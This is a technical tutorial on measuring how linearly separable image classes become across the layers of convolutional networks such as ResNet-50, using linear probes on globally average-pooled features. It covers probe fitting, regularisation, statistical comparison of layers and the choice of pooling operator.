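# Measuring how abstraction develops across the layers of a convolutional network with spatially pooled features

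## What the method measures and where it came from

A convolutional neural network is a machine-learning model, most common in image recognition, that passes a picture through a series of layers. Each layer computes a new description of the picture from the previous one, and researchers routinely call the later descriptions more abstract. One way to measure this is to take a trained network, reduce each layer's output to one number per filter, and train a simple classifier on each layer's numbers to name what the picture shows. The classifier's accuracy on held-out images, plotted layer by layer, is the accuracy curve. A rising curve means the classes get easier to tell apart with depth. Whether the descriptions also get more abstract depends on what "abstract" means, and the literature uses the word in at least three ways.

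### One image through a small network

In *Kernel Analysis of Deep Networks*, Montavon, Braun and Müller (2011) trained a network to recognise handwritten digits. The network is small enough to follow by hand. Its input is a greyscale image of 28 × 28 pixels, and its first layer has 100 filters, or channels, each a 5 × 5 grid of weights learned in training. To apply a filter, the computer lays the grid over a patch of the image, multiplies each pixel by the weight on top of it, and adds up the products and a constant. Then it shifts the grid by one pixel and repeats. This sliding operation is called convolution. If the grid has to stay inside the image's borders, it fits in 24 positions across and 24 down, so each filter produces a 24 × 24 grid of responses, called its feature map. A filter with positive weights in its upper rows and negative weights in its lower rows gives high values wherever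 bright ink lies above dark paper, as it does along the underside of the bar of a handwritten 7.

Every response goes through a nonlinearity, a fixed function that acts on each value separately. The digit network uses a sigmoid, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. For photographs, Montavon and colleagues switched to the rectifier, max(0, *x*), which sets negative responses to zero. A pooling step then halves the grid in each direction, leaving 100 maps of 12 × 12. The second layer repeats these steps, but each of its 100 filters spans a 5 × 5 window in all the earlier maps at once, so it can respond to a combination, such as a horizontal edge meeting a slanted one. Its maps are 4 × 4 after pooling. A final layer converts weighted sums of the resulting 1,600 values into ten probabilities, one for each digit.

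The receptive field, meaning the region of the input that can affect one value in a feature map, grows through the network as the resolution drops. With pooling over blocks of 2 × 2, one value in the first layer's pooled maps depends on 6 × 6 pixels and one in the second layer's on 16 × 16, more than half the width of the image. Larger networks usually also add channels as the resolution drops. ResNet-50, a widely used 50-layer network for colour photographs of 224 × 224 pixels, has 256 channels in its first group of blocks and 2,048 in its last, where each map is only 7 × 7. A stage is a run of consecutive layers with the same channel count and resolution.

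Global average pooling (GAP) replaces each feature map with the mean of its values. The resulting vector of pooled features records how strongly each filter responded over the whole image, but not where it responded. In the digit network, this vector has 100 numbers after either layer. In ResNet-50, it has 256 numbers early on and 2,048 at the end.

The classifier that reads them is about as simple as a classifier can be. For each class it multiplies every pooled feature by a weight, adds the products and a constant, and converts the totals into probabilities:

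$$p = \mathrm{softmax}(W h + b)$$

Here *h* is the vector of pooled features, and *W* and *b* are the weights and constants. With 100 features and ten digits, there are 1,000 weights and ten constants to fit. Each image is a point in a space with one axis per feature, and the classifier can divide that space only with flat boundaries. *Representations and generalization in artificial and brain neural networks* describes the responses to dogs as one surface and the responses to cats as another. In early layers the two surfaces wind around each other and no flat boundary can separate them, but in later layers a flat boundary can. Linear separability is the degree to which flat boundaries can separate the classes. A probe is a simple classifier trained on the activations of a frozen network, and a pooled probe is a linear probe that uses pooled features.

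### Three meanings of abstraction

Bengio, Courville and Vincent (2012), in *Representation Learning*, describe the goal of deep learning as "more abstract – and ultimately more useful – representations", and explain abstract features as those more removed from the data. This explanation doesn't specify how the features are removed from the data, and later authors have defined this in different ways.

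One way to define abstraction is by linear separability, so that a layer is more abstract if a weighted sum of its activations can tell the classes apart. Neuroscientists apply the same criterion to the brain. *Representational untangling by the firing rate nonlinearity in V1 simple cells* describes object classes as tangled in the space of pixel intensities and untangled in the inferior temporal cortex, a late stage of visual processing.

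Abstraction can also be understood as invariance. A description is invariant to a change if the change does not alter it, and on this view abstraction means discarding whatever does not matter for the class, such as pose or lighting. Montavon and colleagues had something like this in mind when they expected cats and dogs to be easier to distinguish in late layers because the network would have filtered out occlusion and orientation.

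On the remaining reading, abstraction depends on whether individual features respond to things people have words for. In *Unboxing the Black Box*, Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025) define a feature as an interpretable property encoded in neurons, such as a curve detector. A layer would then be more abstract if its channels responded to wheels or faces while those in earlier layers responded to edges.

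A layer can separate classes linearly without discarding the variation within them, though the two may often occur together. Higgins, Racanière and Rezende (2022), in *Symmetry-Based Representations for Artificial and Biological General Intelligence*, imagine two classes of robots, with and without a body, whose heads and arms vary in shape. A network could collapse each class to a single point, losing the heads and arms, or it could keep all that variation along separate directions, with the two classes still well apart. A linear classifier would do well in both cases, but only the second network would let anyone sort the robots by their arms. Only the classifier's weighted sum has to stay stable when an arm changes shape, so the rest of the layer can vary freely.

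Classes can also be linearly separable in a layer where no channel corresponds to a single nameable concept. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka describe polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated concepts. Since a probe combines all the channels of a layer, it could in principle reach perfect accuracy on a layer made up entirely of such neurons.

A pooled probe directly measures how linearly separable the classes defined by its labels are in a layer's pooled features. It can support conclusions about invariance or nameable features only when combined with other evidence.

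### Why a class gets easier to read when no layer adds information

Everything a layer computes, it computes from the image. Later layers therefore cannot contain anything about the class that the pixels lack, and information theory has a theorem to that effect, the data processing inequality. Write *Y* for the label, *X* for the image and *H* for the activations of some layer. Since *H* depends on *Y* only by way of *X*,

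$$I(Y;H) \le I(Y;X)$$

where *I* is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. The same holds between any layer and the next, so information about the class can only stay level or fall with depth. Yet probes generally do better on deeper layers.

Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, start from this apparent contradiction. Their example is a photograph of the savannah that may or may not show a lion. Whether it does is at most one bit of information. They print the lion both as a hex dump (the raw file written in hexadecimal digits) and as an ordinary picture. They say the hex dump contains more information, but a person deciding whether to run can use only the picture.

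The same thing happens with just two pixels. Let each be black (0) or white (1), and let the class be "there is an edge between them", which is true when they differ. No weighted sum with a threshold gets all four cases right, because if a white pixel on either side alone pushes the sum over the threshold, two white pixels push it even further. Now add a layer with two filters, one for left minus right and one for right minus left, each followed by a rectifier. An edge produces (1, 0) or (0, 1), and a pair without an edge produces (0, 0), so the two outputs add up to 1 if there is an edge and 0 if there isn't. The class is now easier to read, even though the layer has lost information, because (0, 0) doesn't show whether the pixels were both black or both white. The rectifier is essential because a weighted sum of weighted sums is itself a weighted sum. In a network without nonlinearities,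 a linear classifier on a late layer could therefore never do better than one on the pixels.

*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) puts the puzzle down to an assumption in the classical theory, that the observer has unlimited computing power. For such an observer an encrypted message is as informative as the plain text, and a hex dump as good as a picture. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, drop the assumption. They fix a set 𝒱 of models that the observer may use and define

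$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(H \to Y) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid \varnothing) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid H)$$

The last term is the lowest average loss (the negative log of the probability given to the true label) that any model in 𝒱 can reach from the activations *H*, and the term before it is the lowest average loss without them. If 𝒱 contains every possible model, the result is ordinary mutual information. If 𝒱 contains only linear classifiers with a softmax, the result is how much lower the best possible probe's loss is than the loss from predicting the class frequencies. Computation can increase this quantity, as decryption does for a human reader, or reduce it. *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (2021) reaches a similar result from a different definition, for an agent that learns from limited data, and proves that the data processing inequality fails under that definition too.

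Accuracy and loss both summarize how well a linear classifier can predict the class from a layer's features, but accuracy is cruder because it depends only on whether the top-ranked class is correct. The theory doesn't guarantee that accuracy will rise with depth, so each rise is an empirical finding about a particular network.

### From kernel analysis to probes

Montavon and colleagues made the measurement in 2011 with a more complex method. For each layer, they scored the similarity of every pair of images with a Gaussian kernel, a function that falls off with the distance between the two sets of activations. They then used kernel principal component analysis to rank directions by how much the images varied along them under that score. They kept the leading *d* directions, fitted a linear classifier to them and recorded its error. By this standard, a layer is good if a few directions are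 enough for a low error. On 10,000 handwritten digits and 10,000 small greyscale photographs, deeper layers gave more accurate classifiers with fewer directions.

That study computed its kernel components from the same images on which the networks had trained, so its results describe pictures the networks had already learned to classify. Where the classes became separated depended on the architecture. On digits, a plain network without convolutions separated them from its first layers onwards, while the convolutional network did most of the separation in its last layers. On photographs, the plain network did not separate the classes until its last layer, while the convolutional one spread the separation across its layers. At a fixed *d*, the kernel method also gives the classifier the same number of inputs at every layer, however many channels the layer has, an advantage that later work mostly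 gave up.

Around 2013 and 2014, several groups fitted linear classifiers to single layers, mainly to find out which features were worth reusing on new tasks. *DeCAF* (2013) froze a trained network and compared its late layers, omitting the earlier ones on the grounds that they were unlikely to hold a richer semantic representation. *CNN Features off-the-shelf* (2014) trained a linear support vector machine, a standard linear classifier, on the output of every layer of a network called OverFeat and plotted precision against depth, which is effectively an accuracy curve. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) had made a similar comparison alongside its better-known pictures of what filters respond to. Kernel analysis also stayed in use. *Deep Neural Networks Rival the Representation of Primate IT Cortex* (2014) used both kernel analysis and linear classifiers to compare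 networks with recordings from the brain.

Alain and Bengio named the classifiers "probes" and compared them to thermometers placed at many points in a model. The comparison depends on letting no training signal flow from the probe back into the network. They placed probes before and after every convolution, nonlinearity and pooling step in a small digit network, and later probed large networks. They were surprised that linear separability rose so steadily with depth, since ordinary training rewards it only at the last layer.

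The first few layers of Inception v3, another large image network, produce a few million values each, and a probe on all the values from one of these layers would take up gigabytes. To save storage, Alain and Bengio suggested keeping a random subset of the values, projecting them onto fewer dimensions, or pooling each channel over height and width. They used pooling for ResNet-50, and the probes' error fell at almost every step from one probed layer to the next.

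Probing then spread to language models and became part of mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer what networks compute. According to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), researchers use probes to compare how strongly successive layers encode a property, to audit models for sensitive information, and to find candidates for causal experiments. Barez, Wu and colleagues caution that a probe's success does not prove that the model uses the property.

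## Running the measurement step by step

A pooled-probe measurement needs a trained network, a set of labelled images, and software for logistic regression (the softmax classifier described above). The labels can be the classes the network learned or any other property of the images. The steps are simple, but a mistake in most of them produces a believable curve and no error message, so each step needs its own check.

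### Freezing the network and choosing where to read it

Alain and Bengio use a stop-gradient command to keep the probe's training from changing the network. A researcher who saves the activations to disk first doesn't need the command, because the probe then trains only on the saved activations.

Batch normalisation can still distort the features if the network is left in training mode. In the ResNet family, which *Deep Residual Learning* (2016) introduced, a batch normalisation layer follows every convolution and rescales each channel using a mean and a variance. In training mode, the layer computes these from the current batch, so the features of one image depend on the other images in the batch. In evaluation mode, it uses fixed averages stored during training. Running one image in two different batches shows whether the mode is wrong, because in evaluation mode the image's activations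 should match up to rounding.

Pretrained networks also need pixels in a particular format. According to Keras' *ResNet models*, the pretrained ResNet-50 in the Keras software library needs its colour channels in the order blue, green, red, each centred on zero. If the pixels aren't converted, the network still produces activations and the probes still produce a curve, though probably a lower one. The easiest way to catch this error is to run the network's own classifier on the test images and compare its accuracy with the published figure.

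The next step is to choose which layers to measure. ResNet-50 has 16 blocks, each with three convolutions and a shortcut that adds the block's input to their result. Measuring once per block, after this addition, avoids two problems with measuring at every convolution. In the first stage, the three convolutions in each block have 64, 64 and 256 channels, so a curve through all of them would zigzag partly because the number of pooled features changes. A measurement inside a block also misses whatever the shortcut carries past it.

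In ResNet-50 a rectifier follows the addition, and averaging a feature map before or after the rectifier affects which maps can be told apart. For example, the four-value maps (−3, 1, 1, 1) and (0, 0, 0, 0) both average 0 before the rectifier, but average 0.75 and 0 after it. The reverse happens with (−4, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 0, 0), which average −1 and 0 before the rectifier but are identical after it.

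A reading taken straight after a convolution is the least useful for GAP. A 1 × 1 convolution computes, at each position, a weighted sum of the channels there, and the mean of a weighted sum is the same weighted sum of the means:

$$\mathrm{GAP}(Ax + b) = A\,\mathrm{GAP}(x) + b$$

A pooled probe placed between a convolution and the next rectifier can therefore express nothing that a pooled probe on the convolution's input couldn't. For filters larger than 1×1 that are applied at every position, this holds except for effects at the image's borders. Any real gain from the convolution appears after the rectifier, so if the layer is measured before it, the curve will show the gain at a later layer.

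Alain and Bengio probed unpooled activations in their digit network. While the weights were still random, the first rectifier brought the largest single improvement. After training, the probes' test error fell from each reading to the next, except for a small kink just before the rectifier of a fully connected layer. For a pooled probe, reading after the rectifier is usually the better default, because ResNet-50's own classifier also pools there. A study should use the same reading point in every block.

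### Extracting, pooling and storing

For channel *c*, with a feature map of *r* rows and *s* columns and the value *a* at each position, GAP is

$$h_c = \frac{1}{rs}\sum_{i=1}^{r}\sum_{j=1}^{s} a_c(i,j)$$

Another pooling operator, such as the maximum, would replace this formula and leave the rest of the procedure unchanged.

Fitting a probe usually takes many passes over the training images, but the frozen network gives the same activations each time, so the network needs to process each image only once. With ResNet-50, Alain and Bengio could process about 100 images a second through the network and read about 6,000 a second from stored features. ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled photographs with 1,000 classes, has 1.28 million training images. At those speeds, one pass takes about three and a half hours through the network and three and a half minutes from disk. Twenty passes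 through the network would take about 71 hours, while extracting the features once and reading them 20 times takes under five hours.

Pooling before saving keeps the files manageable. After pooling, the outputs of the 16 blocks total 15,104 features per image, or about 77 gigabytes for all of ImageNet's training images at four bytes per number. Without pooling, they would total about 5.5 million values per image and 28 terabytes for the whole set.

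If the program shuffles the images while extracting features to store but reads the labels in their original order, every probe trains on wrong labels. The curve is then flat at chance level across all layers, which makes this one of the easier mistakes to notice.

### Putting every feature on the same scale

Pooled features can differ greatly in size between channels and between layers. Standardising gives each one a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1:

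$$z_c = \frac{h_c - \mu_c}{\sigma_c}$$

The mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ* are computed from the probe's training images and reused for the validation and test images. Computing them on all the images would leak information about the test set into the probe. A channel that never responds has a standard deviation of zero and has to be removed. A channel that responds to only a handful of training images has a tiny standard deviation, so a single strong response in a test image can produce a very large standardized value.

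The features are scaled so that those with little variation don't need large weights. Without scaling, a feature with a standard deviation of 0.01 needs a weight of 100 to move a class score as far as a feature with a standard deviation of 1 does with a weight of 1. The usual penalty on squared weights is 10,000 times as large for the larger weight. Gradient descent, which changes the weights in small steps, may also not reach that weight before training stops.

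In *Rethinking Evaluation Protocols of Visual Representations Learned via Self-supervised Learning*, Lee, Yoon and colleagues (2023) measured how much a probe's accuracy depends on the recipe used to fit it. They probed six models that had learned from images without labels, all of them vision transformers rather than convolutional networks. They used three published recipes, which differed in settings such as learning rate and batch size. Under the recipe for a model called DINO, DINO scored 76.86% on ImageNet and another model, MoCo v3, scored 47.84%. Under the MoCo v3 recipe, DINO scored 70.53% and MoCo v3 scored 73.20%. When Lee and colleagues normalised each feature before the probe, DINO led by about three points under both recipes.

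These comparisons were between models, but the layers of one network can differ in scale in the same way. If the features are unscaled and every probe is trained with the same recipe, a dip in the accuracy curve may only mean that the recipe doesn't suit that layer's features. Repeating the measurement with a second recipe is an easy check, because a real dip should still appear. A nearest-neighbour classifier is another easy check. It gives each image the most common label among the closest training images, and has no learning rate to tune. *A Closer Look at Benchmarking Self-Supervised Pre-training with Image Classification* (2024) also found that nearest-neighbour and linear-probe accuracy correlate highly on normalised features.

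Some studies scale each image instead of each feature. Zheng, Zhao and colleagues (2016), in *Good Practice in CNN Feature Transfer*, took the square root of every pooled value and then scaled each image's vector to length 1. This evens out differences in overall response strength between images, but a channel with small values still has small values. The square root also works only after a rectifier, since negative numbers have no real square root.

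Standardising each channel separately does not remove correlations between channels. Two channels can each have a standard deviation of 1 and still rise and fall almost together, so that their difference barely varies. If the class depends on that difference, the probe needs two large weights of opposite sign. Batra, Khandelwal and colleagues (2026) warn in *Reading Between the Layers*, a study of probes on text models, that such weights can amplify the noise of a finite sample. The choice of regularisation determines how freely the probe can use them.

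### Fitting a separate probe at each layer

Written out for image *i*, with standardised features *z*, and class *k*, the softmax probe is

$$p_{ik} = \frac{\exp(w_k \cdot z_i + b_k)}{\sum_{j}\exp(w_j \cdot z_i + b_j)}$$

Fitting it means finding the weights and constants that minimise

$$L(W,b) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p_{i,y_i} + \lambda \lVert W\rVert^2$$

over the *N* training images, where *y* is the true label. The first term is the average loss from the definition of usable information, known as the cross-entropy. The second is the sum of all squared weights times the regularisation strength λ, which makes large weights costly.

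If λ is too low, a probe with 2,048 features and few images fits chance patterns in its training set. Its training accuracy climbs towards 100% while its accuracy on other images stays much lower. If λ is too high, both accuracies are low because the penalty keeps the probe's weights too small. The best value depends on how many features a layer has and how the class information is spread across them, so using one λ for the whole network will usually favour some layers over others. If changing the shared λ changes the shape of the curve, the curve partly reflects the regularisation. The remedy is to try a range of values at each layer, for example every power of ten from 10⁻⁶ to 10, and keep the one with the best accuracy on validation images. If the best value is at either end of the range, the range needs extending.

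Published recipes often skip this. Batra and colleagues used one learning rate and one weight decay, which is closely related to λ, for every layer of 25 models. *IConE* (2026), a paper on learning from images without labels, standardised its features but kept the default regularisation of the Python library scikit-learn. That default keeps the weight of the penalty fixed while the loss is summed over all images, which corresponds to λ = 1/(2*N*) in the formula above. The *IConE* experiments used sets of 500 to 5,000 images, so λ was about ten times smaller for the largest set than for the smallest. *Compressive Visual Representations* (2021) switched weight decay off and tried five learning rates from 0.05 to 0.4, choosing between them on a validation set. The same search would work for each layer separately.

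The probe also has to finish training. As Alain and Bengio note, the loss is convex, so the optimiser can't get stuck in a local minimum, and with λ above zero there is exactly one best set of weights. A probe that stops early falls short of those weights, and it falls further short on layers whose features are slower to fit. The signs of stopping early are a training loss that is still falling at the end and an accuracy that changes when the number of steps is doubled. *IConE* used L-BFGS, a standard optimiser for smooth problems, with a limit of 1,000 iterations, and any run that hits such a limit has not converged.

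Some researchers stop training early to keep the weights small and prevent overfitting. Alain and Bengio did this in the digit experiment, using 10,000 validation images to choose the stopping point. An explicit λ is easier to interpret when comparing layers, because the result doesn't depend on how fast the optimiser moves.

### Testing, repeating and reporting intervals

The measurement needs three sets of images, one to fit the probe, one to choose λ, and one to test the result. *When Softmax Fails at the Top* (2026), another study of learning without labels, split the labelled training images 80/20 into probe-training and validation images, kept class proportions the same in both parts, and used a separate test set. The test images should not have been used to train the network or to fit or tune the probe. Late layers may separate the network's training images better than other images,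 so testing on those training images would inflate the late layers' scores most.

Choosing the best layer on the test images is a common mistake that inflates the layer's measured accuracy. Suppose all 16 blocks of a network had the same true accuracy of 70% and a study measured each on 1,000 test images. The standard error would be about 1.4 points, and the highest of 16 independent measurements would exceed the true accuracy by about 2.6 points on average. Measurements made on the same test images tend to have correlated errors, which makes the overshoot smaller but doesn't remove it. A gap between the chosen layer's accuracy on the test images and on a fresh set reveals the mistake. Choosing the layer on the validation images and scoring it once on the test images prevents it.

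Studies usually repeat the measurement over several random seeds, but the seeds control different things in different studies. A fully converged probe gives the same answer whatever its starting weights, so varying the probe's seed measures only the noise from incomplete or noisy optimisation. *When Softmax Fails at the Top* fitted five probes with different seeds to each of four trained networks per setting, which separates optimisation noise from variation between networks. Zheng and colleagues randomly split most of their datasets into training and test images ten times, so their average covers variation between splits. New splits are enough for a claim about one particular network, but a claim about an architecture in general needs several networks with different initial weights.

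Confidence intervals for single layers can hide a real difference between two of them, because both probes tend to fail on the same hard images. Suppose that, out of 1,000 test images, only layer A's probe is right on 30 and only layer B's is right on 10, so layer A leads by two percentage points. If both accuracies are around 70% and are treated as independent, the 95% interval for the difference is two points give or take four, which includes zero. A paired comparison uses only the 40 images on which the probes disagree, and its 95% interval runs from about 0.8 to 3.2 points.

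The paired bootstrap estimates an interval for the difference between two layers without a formula. It draws test images at random from the original set, with repeats allowed, to form a new set, then computes the difference between the layers on that new set. It does this thousands of times, and the middle 95% of the differences form the interval. Batra and colleagues used a paired bootstrap to compare two rules for choosing a layer over 383 evaluations, and found an advantage of 1.20 points with an interval from 0.85 to 1.54.

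In outline, the whole procedure is:

```
set the network to evaluation mode and freeze its weights
check its own classifier against the published accuracy

for each image:
    run the network once
    for each chosen layer:
        save the mean of every feature map

for each chosen layer:
    compute mean and standard deviation of each feature on the training images
    standardise training, validation and test features with them
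    for each regularisation strength:
        fit a softmax probe until the training loss stops falling
        record its accuracy on the validation images
    keep the strength with the best validation accuracy
    score that probe once on the test images

bootstrap the test images for intervals on layers and on differences
repeat with new splits or newly trained networks
```

### The ResNet-50 measurement

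Alain and Bengio applied pooled probes to Keras's ResNet-50, which was already trained on ImageNet. They placed one probe at the input and one after each of the 16 blocks, and used each probe to predict which of 1,000 classes an image belonged to. The table lists their validation errors by depth, along with the map sizes they reported and those specified in *Deep Residual Learning*.

| Stage | Blocks | Pooled features | Printed map size | Standard map size | Probe error after each block |
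|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input image | none | 3 | 224 × 224 | 224 × 224 | 0.99 |
| First | 1–3 | 256 | 28 × 28 | 56 × 56 | 0.94, 0.89, 0.88 |
| Second | 4–7 | 512 | 28 × 28 | 28 × 28 | 0.87, 0.82, 0.79, 0.76 |
| Third | 8–13 | 1,024 | 14 × 14 | 14 × 14 | 0.77, 0.69, 0.67, 0.62, 0.57, 0.51 |
| Fourth | 14–16 | 2,048 | 7 × 7 | 7 × 7 | 0.41, 0.39, 0.31 |

Pooling the input leaves only the photograph's average red, green and blue, and a probe on these three numbers is wrong about 99% of the time. Random guessing would be wrong 99.9% of the time, so the average colour carries a little information about the class. The error falls to 31% by the last block. Later probes also have more input features, so depth alone may not explain the whole drop.

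The printed size of the first stage, 28 × 28, is almost certainly a misprint. The network's first convolution halves the image from 224 to 112 pixels a side, and a pooling step halves it again to 56. In a later release of the Keras code, the first stage keeps that size. The printed size also conflicts with the text, where Alain and Bengio describe three places where the maps shrink while the channels increase. With 28 × 28 maps in the first stage, there would be only two. The pooled probe gets 256 numbers either way, so the misprint doesn't affect the probe errors in the table. A full-map probe would have 802,816 inputs per image at the standard size and 200,704 at the printed one.

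The error rises only once, from 0.76 after block 7 to 0.77 after block 8. If the figures come from all 50,000 ImageNet validation images, each has a standard error of about 0.002, so a true difference of 0.01 would be too large to explain by the choice of images. But the table gives only two decimals, and the unrounded difference could be anything from just above zero to just under 0.02. Block 8 is also the first with 1,024 channels, and the same rise would appear if the probe there needed more training or a different λ. Alain and Bengio call the curve "almost perfectly monotonic", and one set of rounded errors can't support a stronger claim.

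Only the last block's probe can be checked against the network's own classifier, which is also a softmax on globally averaged features. *Deep Residual Learning* reports an error of 22.85% for ResNet-50, about eight points below the last probe's. Part of the gap comes from the testing method, since that figure averages the predictions for ten crops of each image, which usually lowers the error. Another part may come from where the features were read. The layer names in the table (add_1 to add_16) suggest that Alain and Bengio read each block after the addition and before the rectifier, whereas the network's classifier pools after the rectifier. The rest could come from incomplete fitting, which they considered acceptable for a tool meant to build intuition. If so, the errors of the other 16 probes may also be higher than they would be with full fitting, possibly by different amounts.

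## Choosing how to pool over space

Very different feature maps can become identical after global average pooling (GAP). For example, a 4 × 4 map with a single 8 and fifteen zeros has the same average, 0.5, as one with eight 1s and eight zeros, although the first contains one strong match to its filter and the second contains weak matches over half the image. Max pooling would distinguish them, giving 8 and 1. The choice of pooling operator therefore determines which differences between images are available to the probe. It can also change the shape of the accuracy curve across layers, because the same operator may discard more information at one depth than at another.

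### What each operator keeps

The table shows the output of six operators on these two maps, where the 8 is in the top left quarter and the 1s fill the top half. The last column gives the number of values each operator produces for a layer with *C* channels.

| Operator | Single 8 | Eight 1s | Values per layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.5 | 0.5 | *C* |
| Maximum | 8 | 1 | *C* |
| Maximum with a threshold of 4 | 1 | 0 | *C* |
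| Generalised mean, *p* = 3 | 3.17 | 0.79 | *C* |
| 2 × 2 grid of averages | 2, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 4*C* |
| Gram matrix (diagonal entry) | 64 | 8 | *C*(*C* + 1)/2 |

A thresholded maximum records only whether any response exceeds a set threshold. It is used in a solver for Bongard problems, which are visual puzzles of twelve images each. The result depends heavily on the threshold, since a value of 0.5 would give 1 for both maps.

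The generalised mean lies between the average and the maximum:

$$h_c = \left(\frac{1}{rs}\sum_{i,j} a_c(i,j)^p\right)^{1/p}$$

Generalized-mean pooling takes the average when *p* = 1 and approaches the maximum as *p* grows. It needs non-negative values, so it belongs after a rectifier. It also adds a parameter to tune, and using a different *p* at each layer would make the layers harder to compare.

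Grid pooling divides the map into cells and averages each one. It is the only operator in the table whose output would change if the 8 moved to another quarter. Each entry of a Gram matrix is the sum of the position-by-position products of two channels, so each diagonal entry is one channel's sum of squares.

Averaging usually works better than taking the maximum. Zheng and colleagues compared the two on a late layer of a 19-layer network, and averaging did better on eight of nine datasets. The exception was a set of bird photographs in which the birds fill little of the frame, so zeros dominate the mean. If two of the 49 positions in a 7 × 7 map have a response of 10 and the rest are zero, the mean is only 0.41. Yang and Ramanan, in *Multi-scale recognition with DAG-CNNs*, also got consistently worse results with the maximum on photographs of indoor scenes. The maximum also depends on the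 map size, which is a drawback when plotting accuracy across layers. In ResNet-50, it is the highest of 3,136 values in the first stage and of 49 in the last, so a stray response has many more chances to set the value in the first stage.

*Pool Me Wisely* (2025) compared pooling operators in transformers and found that averaging was generally the best fixed operator on vision tasks, while the maximum and the sum were consistently worse. A probe on pooled features wouldn't show the gap between sum and average, because on feature maps of the same size the sum is the average times a constant, and standardising removes the constant.

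Averaging is the standard choice in convolutional networks, according to *Attention, Please! Revisiting Attentive Probing Through the Lens of Efficiency* (2025), but newer probes use attention, which learns how much weight to give each position. When an attention module computes those weights from the image's activations, the readout is no longer linear. High accuracy may then come partly from the readout, so these probes are poorly suited to measuring linear separability.

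### Why averaging commutes with convolution

GAP commutes with a 1 × 1 convolution, meaning that the two can swap order, and the same is nearly true of larger filters. Let *x* be the maps that enter a convolution and *y* the maps that leave it, before any nonlinearity. Output channel *c* at position (*i*, *j*) is

$$y_c(i,j) = b_c + \sum_d \sum_{u,v} w_{cd}(u,v)\, x_d(i+u,\, j+v)$$

where *d* runs over the input channels and (*u*, *v*) over the cells of the filter. Averaging both sides over all positions leaves, for each weight, the mean of a shifted copy of an input map. Ignoring borders and stride, a shift doesn't change a map's mean, so every weight in one filter slice multiplies the same number:

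$$\mathrm{GAP}(y)_c = b_c + \sum_d \Big(\sum_{u,v} w_{cd}(u,v)\Big)\, \mathrm{GAP}(x)_d$$

Only the sum of the weights matters, and their arrangement within the filter drops out. Write *S* for the matrix of these sums and *h* for the pooled input. A probe with weights *W* and constants *k* on the pooled output then computes

$$W(Sh + b) + k = (WS)h + (Wb + k)$$

The right-hand side is a pooled probe on the previous layer, so the best pooled probe after the convolution cannot have a lower loss than the best one before it. It can have a higher loss if, for example, the convolution has fewer output channels than input channels. Batch normalisation in evaluation mode only rescales and shifts each channel, so the result also holds after batch normalisation, up to the next rectifier. Measured accuracies may still differ slightly in either direction, because the convolution rescales the features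 and so changes which weights the regularisation penalises.

The first convolution has only three input channels, so its pooled outputs before the rectifier depend only on the image's mean red, green and blue, however many filters it has. Alain and Bengio's probe on those three means had an error of 0.99, and a probe on the pooled outputs could hardly do better.

Edge detectors show what the rectifier adds. A filter that subtracts each pixel from its right-hand neighbour gives 0, 1, 0, −1, 0 on the row 0 0 1 1 0 0, and 1, −1, 1, −1, 0 on the row 0 1 0 1 0 0. Both sets of responses average zero. After the rectifier, the averages are 0.2 and 0.4, because the pooled value now measures how many times the row brightens from left to right, which is once in the first row and twice in the second.

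Bruna and Mallat (2012), in *Invariant Scattering Convolution Networks*, used this reasoning to design a network with fixed wavelet filters. Wavelets are short waves whose weights sum to zero, so their average response is zero for every image. Another linear step that treats all positions alike would leave the average at zero, so the network takes the absolute value of the responses before averaging. *Understanding Deep Convolutional Networks* (2016) notes that a rectifier gives nearly the same result, up to a factor of 2.

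The pattern also appears in trained networks. Yang and Ramanan fitted linear classifiers to all 20 layers of AlexNet, an early image network, counting each convolution, rectifier and pooling step as a layer. Accuracy tended to jump at the rectifiers, particularly the early ones. They explained that a linear classifier can already learn what a convolution does.

A flat step before a rectifier is therefore not evidence that the convolution does nothing useful, which is another reason to read features after rectifiers. This matters less for Alain and Bengio's ResNet-50 curve, because each block has two rectifiers before the point where they seem to have read its features.

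Borders and stride make the identity approximate. Most networks surround each map with zeros (zero padding) so that the filters fit at the edges. A weight one row above or below the centre of a 3 × 3 filter then misses one row of the map, which is under 2% of a 56 × 56 map but 14% of a 7 × 7 one. With a stride of 2, the filter moves two positions at a time, so each weight is applied to only a quarter of the positions. The four possible quarters have almost the same mean in a smooth photograph, but in a one-pixel checkerboard two would be entirely black and two entirely white.

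### Why pooling costs more in early layers

A capital T and a capital L each consist of one horizontal and one vertical bar. An early layer that detects short edges responds to nearly the same edges in both letters, and averaging over space discards their positions, so the pooled features barely differ. In a deep layer, the receptive field may cover the whole letter, so a channel can respond to how the bars are arranged, and its mean then separates T from L. Averaging therefore discards less of the useful spatial information in deep layers, which is part of the reason the accuracy curve rises.

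Bruna and Mallat show two images that look very different but have the same averages after the first layer of wavelets. The images' averages differ after a second layer, which filters the first layer's maps before averaging them and so recovers some of the structure that the first average lost.

Fan, Xian and colleagues (2020), in *Analyzing the Dependency of ConvNets on Spatial Information*, measured how much networks depend on the spatial arrangement of features at each depth. They trained VGG-16, a network with 13 convolutional layers, on small images in 100 classes, and randomly shuffled positions within each feature map during training and testing. Accuracy was 74.10% without shuffling, 74.07% with shuffling in the last 30% of the convolutional layers, 71.44% in the last 54%, and 57.05% in the last 77%. When they shuffled all the input pixels, accuracy fell to 16.02%.

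In a second experiment, Fan and colleagues averaged the maps partway through the network and replaced the remaining convolutions with fully connected layers. On ImageNet, making this change to the last 6% of ResNet-50's blocks lowered accuracy from 75.47% to 74.57%. On a version of ImageNet with images shrunk to 32 × 32 pixels, changing about half of the blocks lowered accuracy by 6.92 points.

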